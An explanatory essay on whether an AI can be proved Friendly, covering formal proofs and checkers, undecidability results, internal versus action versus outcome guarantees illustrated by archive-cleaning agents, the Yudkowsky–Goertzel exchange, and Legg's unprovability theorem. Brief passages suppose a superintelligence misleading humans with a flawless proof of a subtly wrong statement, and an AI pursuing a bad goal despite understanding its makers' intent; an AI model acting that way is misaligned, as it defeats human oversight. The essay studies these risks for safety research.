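# Can an AI Be Proved Friendly and Still Be Capable? What Proofs About AI Systems Guarantee and What They Cost

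## What it would mean to prove an AI friendly

Friendly AI is artificial intelligence whose goals and behaviour reliably benefit humans. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) describes the design features he thought a benevolent AI would need. A 2006 draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, is more technical. It treats an AI as an "optimization process", a system that steers the future into a small region of what is possible. The task is then to create a powerful optimization process whose target is good for people. Yudkowsky capitalises "Friendly" to distinguish this sense from the everyday one, so an AI with a pleasant manner but a harmful target is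 not Friendly.

Programmers mostly gain confidence in software by testing it, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A proof can cover every input, including those nobody thought of. This appeals to researchers who expect AI systems to act in situations their designers never saw.

Suppose a company with a nearly full document archive gives an AI the job of freeing storage space. The AI can delete files, compress them and merge duplicates, but it must never destroy a signed contract. The company can easily measure success in gigabytes freed, but safety is harder to measure. A month in which no contract was destroyed is weak evidence about the next month, when somebody may upload scans unlike anything the AI has handled before. The company would therefore like a proof that the AI will never destroy a signed contract.

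### Formal proofs and checkers

A formal proof is a finite list of statements in an artificial language with an exact grammar. Each statement is either an axiom, which is taken as given, or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference. The last statement is the one to be proved. Checking a proof takes no insight, because a program can compare each statement with the axioms and rules. After finitely many comparisons, it either accepts the proof or finds an error.

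Suppose the archive AI were a very simple clean-up program, and that two axioms described it and its archive:

1. The program deletes a file only if the file carries the label "temporary".
2. No file with the label "temporary" is a signed contract.

Let *f* be any file that the program deletes. By axiom 1, *f* carries the label. By axiom 2, *f* is not a signed contract. Hence the program deletes no signed contract. The argument holds for any number of files, including files that do not exist yet. But the conclusion is guaranteed only if the axioms are true. If a clerk labels a signed lease "temporary", the program deletes the lease even though the proof contains no mistake.

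A specification is the formal statement that a proof is meant to establish. For the archive, the specification might be that, at every moment, every signed contract has at least one intact copy. A certificate is a finite piece of evidence, such as a formal proof, that a terminating procedure can check. A checker is a procedure that accepts a program only when given a certificate that the specification holds.

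A checker is sound if every program it accepts satisfies the specification. It is complete if it accepts every program that satisfies the specification. Either property is easy to get alone, since a procedure that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. An unsound checker may let through an AI that destroys contracts. A sound but incomplete checker never does this, but it rejects some programs that would have been safe, possibly the most useful ones. The company then loses task performance by insisting on a certificate.

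Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. As *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains, a human or a machine constructs the proof, and a small trusted program verifies that every step follows from the rules of logic. If that program is correct, the proof can come from a careless student or an opaque neural network, and nobody has to trust either of them.

### Four theorems about what procedures and proofs cannot do

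Arguments that nobody can certify an advanced AI usually draw on one of four results from mathematical logic.

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure answers this correctly for every program and input. Logicians call such a problem undecidable.

Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends the result about whether programs stop to their behaviour in general. A property of programs is semantic if it depends on what a program does rather than how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property, such as "never destroys a signed contract".

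Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, is about consistent formal systems, which never prove both a statement and its negation. If such a system includes basic arithmetic and an algorithm can list its axioms, the system cannot prove every true statement about the natural numbers.

Gödel proved in his second incompleteness theorem that no consistent formal system with a computable set of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. An AI that reasons within such a system therefore cannot use that system to prove that its own reasoning is consistent.

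The halting theorem and Rice's theorem concern procedures that must handle every program, and Gödel's theorems concern what a whole formal system can prove. None of them implies that a particular useful program cannot be proved safe. Yudkowsky gave the example that, by Rice's theorem, nobody can determine whether an arbitrary computational system multiplies, yet engineers build chips that multiply reliably because they choose designs they understand. Similarly, a civil engineer can certify a bridge for 30-ton vehicles without assessing arbitrary heaps of steel, because she designs that one bridge with a safety margin. The theorems do not settle whether anyone can choose an understandable design for a very capable AI.

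### Where the hope came from

Yudkowsky also used chip verification as his model for self-modifying AI. In a September 2005 mailing-list comment, reprinted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, he observed that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided within the age of the universe. Instead, a human engineer picks the lemmas (the intermediate results), a theorem-proving program fills in the formal steps between them, and a simple verifier checks the steps. *Proof Engineering in the Large*, by the Intel engineers Kaivola and Kohatsu, describes a version of this practice. They verified the operations of the Pentium 4's floating-point division and square-root unit by human-guided theorem proving, and left the low-level steps to model checking, an automated and exhaustive search through a circuit's possible states.

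What Yudkowsky valued in formal proof was that its reliability does not decay with length. Imagine an informal argument in which each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of hiding a slip, independently of the rest. Ten steps are sound with probability 99 per cent. Ten thousand steps are sound with probability 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Machine checking removes the separate chance of a slip at each step. What remains is a shared dependence on the axioms and the checker, and this does not grow as the proof gets longer. Yudkowsky did not call such proofs certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent for all anyone knows. His claim was conditional: if the system is consistent, ten thousand steps are as reliable as ten. (In the 2006 chapter the figure is ten billion.)

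For the simplest kind of safety claim, it is enough that the formal system used for the proof is consistent, even though a consistent system can prove some false statements. Suppose a system proves that program *p* never deletes a protected file, but on some input *p* deletes one at step 5,000. Those 5,000 steps are a finite calculation, which a system with basic arithmetic can reproduce line by line as a proof that *p* deletes a protected file. The system would then prove both a statement and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system with basic arithmetic therefore proves "never" claims of this sort only when they are true. But a consistent system can prove a false claim that something good will eventually happen, for example that *p* will at some point free some space. Trusting proofs of these claims requires assuming more about the axioms than that they are consistent.

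Yudkowsky wanted so durable a guarantee because he expected an advanced AI to rewrite its own code many times. Critics told him that such an AI would simply rewrite any constraints its makers had imposed. He answered in the 2006 chapter that being able to change one's goals does not give one a motive to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. An AI that intended to keep its goals might still make a mistake in the rewrite, and he thought that proof could help here if the AI could both invent large designs and verify its own steps with extreme reliability. In October 2008 he used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. That December he wrote that the only way he saw to aim narrowly enough to create a Friendly AI was for programmers with strong insight into intelligence to build a mind capable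 of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications".

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the reasoning in an online exchange with critics. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala and a co-author had objected that the Singularity Institute was relying entirely on achieving perfect safety. They argued that if a pure-theory approach had a 10 per cent chance of achieving complete safety, a strategy with a 40 per cent chance of achieving 40 per cent safety would be better. Yudkowsky replied that perfection was never the aim. He argued that any fixed and independent chance of corrupting the goals at each self-modification accumulates to near certainty over a billion modifications, so a designer who believes that a scheme is 40 per cent safe has probably not noticed that its real chance of failure is close to 1. The arithmetic is the same as for the informal proof: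 with a one-in-a-hundred-million risk per rewrite, the goals have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving a billion rewrites.

The arithmetic is correct, and small risks at each rewrite can add up to a large one over a long enough run. But it doesn't follow that formal proof is the only remedy. If the risk fell quickly enough from one rewrite to the next, perhaps because each version was better at checking the one after it, the total risk could stay small without a proof.

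None of these remarks is a promise that an AI will behave well in the world. MIRI's staff try to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because many readers take it as such a promise. MIRI thinks Yudkowsky most likely meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in its friendliness, rather than proofs about its actions or their outcomes in the physical world.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably satisfies requirements humans specify, and they argue that no other path guarantees safe, controlled AGI. They expect advanced AI to do much of the necessary formal verification and mechanistic interpretability, the latter being the attempt to reverse-engineer what a trained neural network computes.

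Some of that division of labour now exists. A June 2026 presentation on the proof assistant Lean, Lean (2026), describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a programming language for smart contracts, in a formal development of 39,000 lines. A borrow checker enforces rules about how parts of a program share data. Anthropic's Claude models repaired broken proofs, carried patterns across and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. This is close to what Yudkowsky described for chips, with an AI in the theorem prover's role. But a borrow checker is a component with an exact mathematical job, and verifying one is far from proving something about an AI, let alone about what is good for people.

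### Safe and capable in the same system

A program that does nothing is perfectly safe for the archive. It deletes no files, so it deletes no signed contracts, and the proof takes one line, but it also frees no space. Such a program satisfies any specification that consists only of prohibitions, so the important question is whether the same system can have both a safety proof and high capability. Let K(*p*) be the performance of program *p* on the task, and let *k* be the level that the best uncertified programs reach. The question is then whether there is a program *p* with a certificate for S(*p*) and with K(*p*) at or near *k*.

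The comparison with uncertified programs matters in practice. Sotala and his co-author argued that developers working without a friendliness requirement would probably build an AI before anyone implemented a provably friendly design. If so, a certified AI much weaker than its rivals would not protect anyone from them.

The question still has three readings, and an argument that is fatal to a "yes" on one of them can be harmless on another.

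On the strictest reading, friendliness and capability must both be proved. The company has one proof that the archive AI never destroys a signed contract and another that it frees at least, say, a fifth of the space in any archive of a certain kind. The capability proof needs its own specification that defines exactly which archives count. Somebody could write that specification for one narrow job, but it is much less clear what the theorem would state for general intelligence, where the tasks are open-ended.

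On a more modest reading, the company proves the safety theorem but only tests capability. It runs the AI on copies of old archives and counts the gigabytes saved. If the AI then does worse on a new archive than the tests suggested, the company runs short of disk space but loses none of its contracts. Testing is reasonable here because the errors it misses do little harm. This reading requires no proof that a powerful system is powerful, so an argument that nobody can give one does not refute it. The safety theorem also need not cover every part of the machinery. MIRI suggested that designers might build only the top control layer of an early AGI to be amenable to formal proof.

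Another option is to let the AI act only where it has a proof, without proving anything in advance about the AI as a whole. The company puts a checker between the AI and the disks. For each deletion, the AI must supply a certificate that every signed contract will survive it, or the checker blocks the deletion. The AI's inner workings can then be completely opaque, and its capability depends on how many useful deletions it can find certificates for. Finding one is easy for the second of two identical files, since a byte-by-byte comparison shows that an intact copy remains. For a folder of unlabelled scans there may be no certificate, and the AI then has to leave the folder alone. If that were true of every file in the archive, the AI would free no space, like the program that does nothing.

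## Proofs about reasoning, about actions and about consequences

A company that asks for a proof that its archive AI is safe could receive a theorem about how the AI reasons, what it does, or what happens as a result. Each kind of theorem needs different axioms, and an AI can meet one kind of guarantee while violating the other two.

We can state the difference exactly with some notation. A history *h* records everything the AI has observed and done so far. The AI's policy π is the rule that turns a history into the next action, so π(*h*) is the action the AI takes after *h*.

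An internal guarantee is about the AI's reasoning. Let *b*(*h*) be the AI's beliefs after *h*, which assign a probability to each way *w* that the world might be. Let its goal be a function *U* that assigns a number to the result of taking action *a* in world *w*. The expected value of an action is the average of *U* over the possible worlds, weighted by those probabilities:

EU(*a*, *h*) = Σ *b*(*h*)(*w*) × *U*(*a*, *w*), summed over all *w*.

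The guarantee then has two clauses:

- For every history *h* and every available action *a*, EU(π(*h*), *h*) ≥ EU(*a*, *h*).
- Every successor, meaning a modified version of itself or a new system that the AI builds and hands control to, satisfies both of these clauses.

The last clause deliberately refers to itself so that it covers every later generation. If it required only that the successor maximise *U*, the successor could build a further system with some other goal. Neither clause requires the beliefs to be true or *U* to be a good goal.

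An action guarantee states that, for a given condition φ on a history and an action, φ(*h*, π(*h*)) holds for every history *h*. It does not refer to beliefs or goals.

An outcome guarantee is about consequences, so it needs a world model, a formal description of the environment. Let *W* be the set of worlds that fit the model, R(π, *w*) the course of events when policy π runs in world *w*, and *G* the set of acceptable courses of events. The guarantee is that R(π, *w*) lies in *G* for every *w* in *W*.

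### Three archive agents

Take an archive of 5,000 gigabytes and fix the four ingredients as follows.

- *U* is the number of gigabytes freed, minus 10,000 for every signed contract that loses its last copy.
- φ allows the AI to delete a file only if its log shows an identical copy elsewhere in the archive.
- *G* requires that every signed contract always have an intact copy, either in the archive or in the company's off-site vault.
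- *W* contains the worlds in which nothing destroys files except the AI and at most one other clean-up program. That program also compares two files before deleting one of them, and neither program can delete anything from the vault.

The Optimist and all its successors always take the action with the highest expected value. But the Optimist is certain that a file with "draft" in its name is never a signed contract, so when somebody saves the only copy of a signed lease under such a name, it deletes the file. The deletion satisfies the internal guarantee, because it was the best action given what the Optimist believed. It still breaks φ, and the result lies outside *G*.

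The Comparer picks pairs of files at random and deletes one file from a pair if the two are identical, so it never breaks φ. One night the other clean-up program compares the same two copies of a contract at the same moment. Each program deletes a different copy, so the vault has none left. The Comparer also fails the internal guarantee, because it may delete a duplicate two-kilobyte memo when it could have deleted a duplicate 50-gigabyte recording.

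The Vault User deletes ten files a day in alphabetical order, but only files that also have a copy in the vault. No contract loses its last copy in any world in *W*. However, the Vault User often deletes the last copy in the archive, which breaks φ, and it frees much less space than it could.

| Agent | Internal guarantee | Action guarantee | Outcome guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimist | holds | fails | fails |
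| Comparer | fails | holds | fails |
| Vault User | fails | fails | holds |

One counterexample is enough to refute an implication, so these agents show that no guarantee on the list implies any other.

### The premises that connect the guarantees

An internal guarantee does lead to good outcomes if enough else is true. For a single decision in a world *w*, the following premises are sufficient:

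1. The AI's beliefs are accurate, in the strong sense that it is certain of the result each action would really have in *w*.
2. *U* is the right goal, in the sense that it ranks every result in *G* above every result outside *G*.
3. At least one available action has a result in *G*.

By premise 1, the expected value of each action equals its real value. By premise 3, some action leads into *G*, and by premise 2, every action that leads elsewhere has a lower value. The action with the highest expected value therefore leads into *G*. If the premises hold in every world in *W*, the outcome guarantee follows. The same argument applies to a long run of decisions, with whole plans in place of single actions.

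Premise 1 requires much more than good judgement. Suppose that deleting a certain kind of folder frees 50 gigabytes, and that one such folder in a thousand contains the only copy of a signed contract. The AI knows this frequency exactly but cannot tell which folder it is. If each gigabyte freed is worth 1 and the penalty for losing a contract is 10,000, deleting a folder has an expected value of 50 − 0.001 × 10,000 = 40. Leaving it alone has a value of 0, so the AI deletes it. After it has deleted a thousand such folders, the chance that the company has lost at least one contract is about 63 per cent. A penalty of 100,000 would stop these deletions, but the AI would still delete any folder of this size with a risk below 1 in 2,000. Any finite penalty would still allow some deletions that risk losing a contract, and an infinite one would forbid them all, however small the risk.

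Getting from an internal guarantee to an action guarantee can be easier. The company could subtract 10,000 from *U* for each deletion that breaks φ. Such a deletion frees at most 5,000 gigabytes, so its value is negative, while doing nothing has a value of zero. Whether a deletion breaks φ depends only on the log, which the AI can read without guessing about the outside world. An AI that maximises this *U* therefore never breaks φ if it reads its log correctly.

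The step from actions to outcomes requires a proof that in every world in *W*, an AI that obeys φ keeps the course of events inside *G*. The Comparer is a counterexample for the φ above. The company could strengthen φ to forbid deletions while the other program is running. If each program also makes new comparisons each time it starts, the copy it compared still exists after the deletion, and obeying the stronger φ keeps events inside *G*.

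The remaining premise is that the real world lies in *W*. If a flood destroys the vault, the Vault User's proof is still valid, but it covers only worlds without floods. Mathematics cannot establish this premise, because only observation can show whether the description *W* fits the real world.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Goertzel

In a 2010 blog post, *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*, Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher and colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Singularity Institute, contrasted his own plans with Yudkowsky's hope for a provably Friendly AI. Yudkowsky replied in a signed comment that Goertzel was arguing against "a bit of a strawman". The proof he intended would cover only the AI's cognitive processes, which take place inside the "highly deterministic environment of a CPU", and would not show that the physical outcome is good. One would try to prove that the AI will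 try to maximise a goal function given its beliefs, and that it will preserve this whole property, including the requirement to preserve it, as it modifies itself.

This is the internal guarantee, and it supports MIRI's reading of what Yudkowsky meant by a proof. Goertzel apologised for giving the wrong impression and rewrote the post to include the comment.

Yudkowsky's comment is short, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. Engineers build a processor so that each instruction has one specified effect, and an internal proof can use those specifications as axioms. Nobody has a comparable description of the physical world. The theorem also covers only what is best "given its beliefs", so bad information can't make it false. If a camera fails and the AI forms a false belief, the AI still does what is best according to that belief.

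Even so, an internal proof depends on a physical machine running the program it describes. Sotala and his co-author argued that people will make compromises and errors when they implement a provably friendly design, so the implementation will not itself be provably friendly and will need the same protections as a design without a proof. Proving the theorem about the running code, instead of an idealised design, would narrow this gap, but somebody could still tamper with the hardware.

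Goertzel accepted the distinction. He called an AI with the property Yudkowsky described "internally" Friendly, and an AI that actually has good effects in the world "physically" Friendly. He found a proof of internal Friendliness interesting mainly as a stepping stone to a proof of physical Friendliness, which seemed harder still.

Goertzel had two worries. One, drawn from Gödel, was that an AGI might contain more algorithmic information (roughly, the length of the shortest program that reproduces it) than any axiom system a human could comprehend. People could then not understand proofs about many of its interesting properties. This is a weak objection to the proof Yudkowsky wanted, because a simple property can hold for a simple reason in a very complicated system. For example, a small fixed control program can limit what an enormous database does. Goertzel made a similar point three days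 later, when he suggested that goal preservation might be provable for an AI with certain fixed parts and noted that fixing them would not limit the AI's algorithmic information.

Goertzel considered it more critical that the connection between internal and physical Friendliness "remains quite unclear". Mathematics applies to the physical world through science, and science extrapolates from a finite number of observations. He imagined aliens who annihilate any planet that produces a being with an IQ over 1,000. An internally Friendly AI could then cause the end of humanity through no fault of its own. Premise 3 above fails in this case, because once the AI exists, no available action leads to a good result. Goertzel thought it reasonable to assume that such cases won't occur, as long as the proof explicitly includes that assumption.

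His other example is harder to rule out by assumption. He wrote that someone using the physics of the 1800s could have proved that nuclear weapons and quantum teleportation were impossible. Each proof would have been valid relative to the laws accepted at the time. A proof of physical Friendliness would likewise be valid relative to a *W* defined by present-day physics, and the real world might lie outside *W*.

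A simple model in Goertzel's post shows where the two kinds of proof differ. At each time step, a rule *q* takes the current states of the AI and its environment and gives the AI's next state. A second rule, *r*, takes the same two states and gives the environment's next state.

An internal proof is about *q* and can cover every possible input from the environment. But people care about the sequence of environments, which also depends on *r*, and Goertzel treated the environment as partly random and not fully known. An internal proof would cover almost everything that happens to uploads (people whose minds run as software) living in the same computer as the AI, because their whole world would be inside the machine. Goertzel pointed out, though, that somebody outside could still attack the computer.

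Goertzel himself aimed for an AGI that is likely to be beneficial under reasonable assumptions about the world, without a proof. He suggested giving the AGI the additional objective of keeping it easy to estimate how well it will achieve its goal within its constraints. Its designers could even require that well-educated, unaugmented humans be able to follow the estimate. This approach gives up certainty but makes a claim about physical results. It could also make the AI less capable, since the AI would have to avoid some effective plans whose results people could not easily predict.

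### How much an internal guarantee is worth

Yudkowsky and Goertzel differed over how much of the problem the proof would solve, not over what it would establish. The answer depends on where one expects things to go wrong. If the main danger is that an AI corrupts its goals over a very large number of rewrites, the internal guarantee removes that danger.

There is also a case for leaving the accuracy of beliefs to the AI. An AI that maximises a good *U* has a reason to find out whether its camera works, or whether there are hostile aliens, because mistakes about such things would reduce the value it achieves. But learning more doesn't fix a bad *U*. Rob Bensinger, who later joined MIRI's communications staff, argued in *The genie knows but doesn't care* that a superintelligent AI could understand what its programmers had meant and still pursue what they had programmed. Premises 1 and 2 are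 therefore independent, and an AI with a bad goal becomes more dangerous as its beliefs improve.

Goertzel also came to see the content of the goal as the harder part. In a series of posts that month, which included *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010), he distinguished between pursuing goals rationally, preserving them through change, and choosing goals that would be beneficial if an AI preserved and pursued them. The internal guarantee covers pursuit and preservation. Goertzel suspected that preservation was "probably not that hard" under fairly limited restrictions on self-modification. He thought the really hard problem was updating the goals as the world changes while keeping their original spirit. If the archive AI's goal defines a signed contract by its ink signature, and the company then moves to electronic signatures, a proof that every successor keeps this goal also proves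 that every successor keeps the outdated definition.

By October 2010 Goertzel was disputing the need for a provably Friendly architecture. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he reconstructed the argument that, without one, an advanced AGI would probably improve itself very quickly to a superhuman level, and would then probably have a mind incompatible with human values, as the vast majority of possible minds are. He agreed that the argument makes sense given its premises, but he did not accept them. Someone who rejects them can still find the internal theorem interesting, but has less reason to delay building AGI until it is proved.

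### Who proves it, and to whom

"Provably Friendly" is also ambiguous about who does the proving. A comment in the discussion under *The genie knows but doesn't care*, most likely by Bensinger himself, separates three meanings:

- Humans prove that a superintelligence is or will be Friendly, without using a superintelligence to do so. Less capable AIs may help.
- The superintelligence proves to itself that it is Friendly, for example before a major edit to its own source code. Humans may be unable to follow the proof.
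- The superintelligence proves to humans that it is Friendly. The proof must be sound, and it must persuade them because it is sound.

This classification is independent of the one by subject matter. For instance, the archive AI could prove to itself either that an edit preserves its goal or that the edited version will still obey φ.

An AI's proofs to itself cannot be a complete safety case, because they are only as good as the system that demands and checks them. An AI with a bad goal can correctly verify that its next version will keep that goal. Somebody therefore has to get the first version right, and the comment describes a dilemma about using AIs to help. Less intelligent AIs are safe to use for this work but may not be smart enough to get the right answer. Highly intelligent AIs would be more useful, but they are dangerous to consult before the problem is solved.

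A small trusted checker can verify a proof addressed to humans even if nobody trusts its source. But according to the comment, humans must be able to understand and verify the proof with enormous confidence. Even with a checker, they still have to understand the axioms and the final statement, and judge whether that statement expresses friendliness. A superintelligence that wanted to mislead them could offer a flawless proof of a subtly wrong statement. The comment also expresses doubt that such proofs would play a major part in practice, at least in the view of most people who favour indirect normativity, in which designers specify how an AI should work out its goals instead of listing them.

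### Proving less than friendliness

Nobody can prove that an AI is friendly without a formal statement of friendliness, but many narrower properties are easy to state formally. Designers could prove as many of these as possible and rely on other methods for the rest.

Some narrow properties limit what a program can access. A program opens a network connection by making a particular system call, which is a request to the operating system. If the archive program's code does not contain that call, and the program cannot change its code or start another program, then it can never open a connection, whatever files it reads. Automatic analysis tools can establish facts like this for many ordinary programs, and can sometimes also show that a program always stops within a fixed number of steps.

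Other properties concern robustness. If the archive stores the instruction "keep this file" as a single bit, an electrical fault that flips the bit turns "keep" into "delete". If the archive stores three copies of the bit and follows the majority, any single flip leaves two correct copies, which can be proved by checking the three cases. A similar proof can apply to how an AI combines people's judgements. Suppose five employees rate the importance of a file at 80, 85, 88, 90 and 92. If the last of them enters 0 by mistake, the average falls from 87 to 68.6, but the median moves only from 88 to 85. No single changed rating can move the median of these five below 85 or above 90, and this holds whether or not anyone knows how important the file really is.

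A property can also compare two versions of a program. The company might demand a proof that the new version deletes a file only if the old version would have deleted it after the same history. This proof doesn't require anyone to define a signed contract. However, the new version inherits the old one's mistakes, and it cannot free more space by deleting files that the old version would have kept.

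Nobody can prove that a neural network that sorts scans will label the next scan correctly, because it may not. Learning theory can bound the network's error rate on new scans, assuming they come from the same source as the training scans. This assumption is again a premise that the real world lies in *W*, and it fails when somebody uploads a new kind of scan.

No collection of such theorems proves that an AI is friendly. An archive program with no network access, three copies of each bit and a robust median can still delete the only copy of a lease. But each theorem rules out a specific kind of failure, and its premises are few enough for people to examine. Some also make a harder theorem unnecessary. If a program provably cannot change its own code or start another program, it creates no successors, so the successor clause of the internal guarantee holds trivially. Such a program also cannot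 improve itself, which is the ability Yudkowsky wanted proofs to make safe.

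## Shane Legg's argument that powerful systems escape proof

Theorems about narrow properties don't settle whether anyone could prove something important about a highly capable general system. A result by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, seems to rule out one such proof. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) shows that very powerful prediction programs exist, but that beyond a certain level nobody can prove that any particular program is one of them.

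A carefully chosen design can avoid the limits set by the halting theorem and Rice's theorem, but not the limit set by Legg's theorem, which applies to every sufficiently powerful predictor individually. If the same were true of safety, nobody could prove a very capable AI friendly.

### Learning to predict a sequence

Legg defines a predictor as a program that takes any finite string of 0s and 1s and outputs one bit, its guess at the next symbol. It may use unlimited time and memory, but it must always answer. It learns a sequence *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃… if there is a number *t* such that for every *n* ≥ *t*, its guess after the first *n* symbols is *x*ₙ₊₁. This means it can make only finitely many mistakes, though nobody needs to know when the last one occurs.

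Legg considers only computable sequences, which are those that some program prints symbol by symbol. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence ω, written KC(ω), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. For a predictor *p*, KC(*p*) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. The sequence 010101… has very low complexity. A sequence that repeats the results of a thousand coin tosses forever almost always has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, because the program has to contain the results. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant, since a program can begin with a fixed translator from one language to another.

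A complex sequence can still be easy to learn. If you toss a coin a million times and then write zeros forever, the sequence has a complexity of about a million bits, yet the program that always guesses 0 makes no mistakes after the millionth symbol. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from 1964, learns every computable sequence, but no computer program can carry it out. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes a basic conflict between two computability requirements on universal predictors, which Putnam had already identified in a critique of Carnap's inductive logic. Legg asked whether a simple computable predictor could learn at least all the simple sequences, if not every sequence.

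### Why a powerful predictor must be complex

For any predictor, Legg constructs a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by making each symbol the opposite of its guess. Suppose the predictor guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when there is a tie. It begins with a tie and guesses 0, so the first symbol is 1. It then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. This restores the tie, and the pattern repeats. The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence, yet the predictor gets every symbol wrong.

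A program that prints the defeating sequence needs only the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. Randomising its guesses gets the predictor to chance accuracy at best, because the construction can use whichever symbol the predictor is less likely to guess.

Let *C*ₙ be the set of all computable sequences with complexity at most *n*, and let *P*ₙ be the set of predictors that learn every sequence in *C*ₙ. Legg's first main theorem is that for every *n*, every predictor *p* in *P*ₙ has KC(*p*) > *n*, up to an additive constant. Since *p* learns every sequence in *C*ₙ, the sequence that defeats *p* must lie outside *C*ₙ, so its complexity is greater than *n*. But its complexity exceeds that of *p* by at most a constant, so the complexity of *p* must be greater than *n* minus that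 constant.

Legg also constructs a predictor in *P*ₙ that is only slightly more complex than this minimum. Some number *h* of the programs with at most *n* bits print symbols forever, and the predictor's code contains *h*. To guess symbol *k* + 1, it runs all the programs with at most *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have printed *k* + 1 symbols. It then picks one whose first *k* symbols match the data and copies its next symbol. For large enough *k*, only the *h* programs that never stop printing reach *k* + 1 symbols, and since there are finitely many of them, the data eventually rule out all the wrong sequences.

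Nearly all the complexity of this predictor lies in the number *h*. If *h* is set too high, the predictor eventually waits forever for output. If *h* is too low, the predictor may stop waiting before the slowest programs have printed their symbols, and so keep failing to predict the sequences they generate. A mathematician could in principle write out one candidate for each possible value of *h* and know that the list contains a predictor in *P*ₙ, but for large *n* she cannot prove that any particular candidate works.

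### Why nobody can prove how powerful it is

Legg proves this for all predictors. Let *F* be a consistent formal system that can express statements of the form "*p* is in *P*ₙ". Then there is a number *m* such that for every *n* > *m* and every predictor *p* in *P*ₙ, *F* cannot prove the true statement "*p* is in *P*ₙ".

The proof resembles Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. For a fixed *n*, a search program goes through all the proofs in *F* until it finds one showing that some program is in *P*ₙ. It then outputs that program and stops. The search program contains a description of *F*, code for listing proofs, and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits. If the search succeeds, the search program is a short description of a predictor in *P*ₙ. But by the first theorem, no such predictor has a description much shorter than *n* bits. For large *n* this is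 a contradiction, so the search never succeeds, and *F* contains no proof that any particular program is in *P*ₙ.

Suppose that *F* and the code for listing proofs take 900 bits, and ignore the additive constants. For *n* = 1,000, the search program needs about 10 bits more, so nothing it outputs can have a complexity above 910 bits. A predictor in *P*₁₀₀₀ has a complexity of about 1,000 bits or more, so the search can't find one. Legg estimated that *m* would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, and 1,000 bits is 125 bytes, or about two lines of text.

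Legg's theorem assumes only that *F* is consistent, but the argument needs slightly more. A consistent system can prove a false statement of the form "*p* eventually stops making mistakes", and the search could then output a program outside *P*ₙ without any contradiction. So any statement of this form that *F* proves must be true.

Stronger axioms raise *m*, but only by roughly the number of bits it takes to write them down. This makes precise Goertzel's worry that an AGI could outgrow any axioms people can comprehend. Legg concluded that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. He extended this conclusion to reinforcement learners, agents that learn to act to gain reward, because they must predict which actions will be rewarded.

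However, the theorem concerns an extraordinary kind of power. Legg also proved that a single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, prints the *n*th symbol within 2ⁿ steps. These include practically every sequence a real computer could keep printing for long. Legg calls the sequences that only complex predictors can learn "practically impossible to compute". So one simple program provably has enormous predictive power, but it is useless in practice. After 100 symbols, it may have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, some 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all.

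If the predictor's time is limited too, a version of the first theorem holds again. Flipping each predicted bit takes almost no time, so every simple and fast predictor fails on some sequence that is nearly as simple and fast to generate. Legg claims this for the theorem about complexity, but not for the one about unprovability.

### The blog argument of September 2006

That September Legg published two posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" and "Unprovability of friendly AI", on his blog, the Vetta Project. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) cite both in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, but only to support the point that formalising Friendliness is subtler than it might seem. The argument for unprovability is known second-hand, without its details. According to Nintil's *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, Legg thought he had a sketch of a proof, "but in the end it wasn't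 solid".

Nintil's author, who writes as Artir, nevertheless suggested that a proof similar to Legg's theorem about prediction might show that provably Friendly AI is impossible. He explained in the comments that the blog sketch was independent of the proof in Legg's doctoral thesis, which he had used as an analogy. The sketch's failure is therefore no reason to doubt the theorem, and the theorem does not repair the sketch because it does not concern friendliness.

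Rigorous versions of the claim were rare for a long time. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects a number of assertions that Friendly AI is impossible and notes the "absence of proofs or rigor" behind them. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) offers a proof that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. This limits what checking algorithms can do, not what someone can prove about a particular system.

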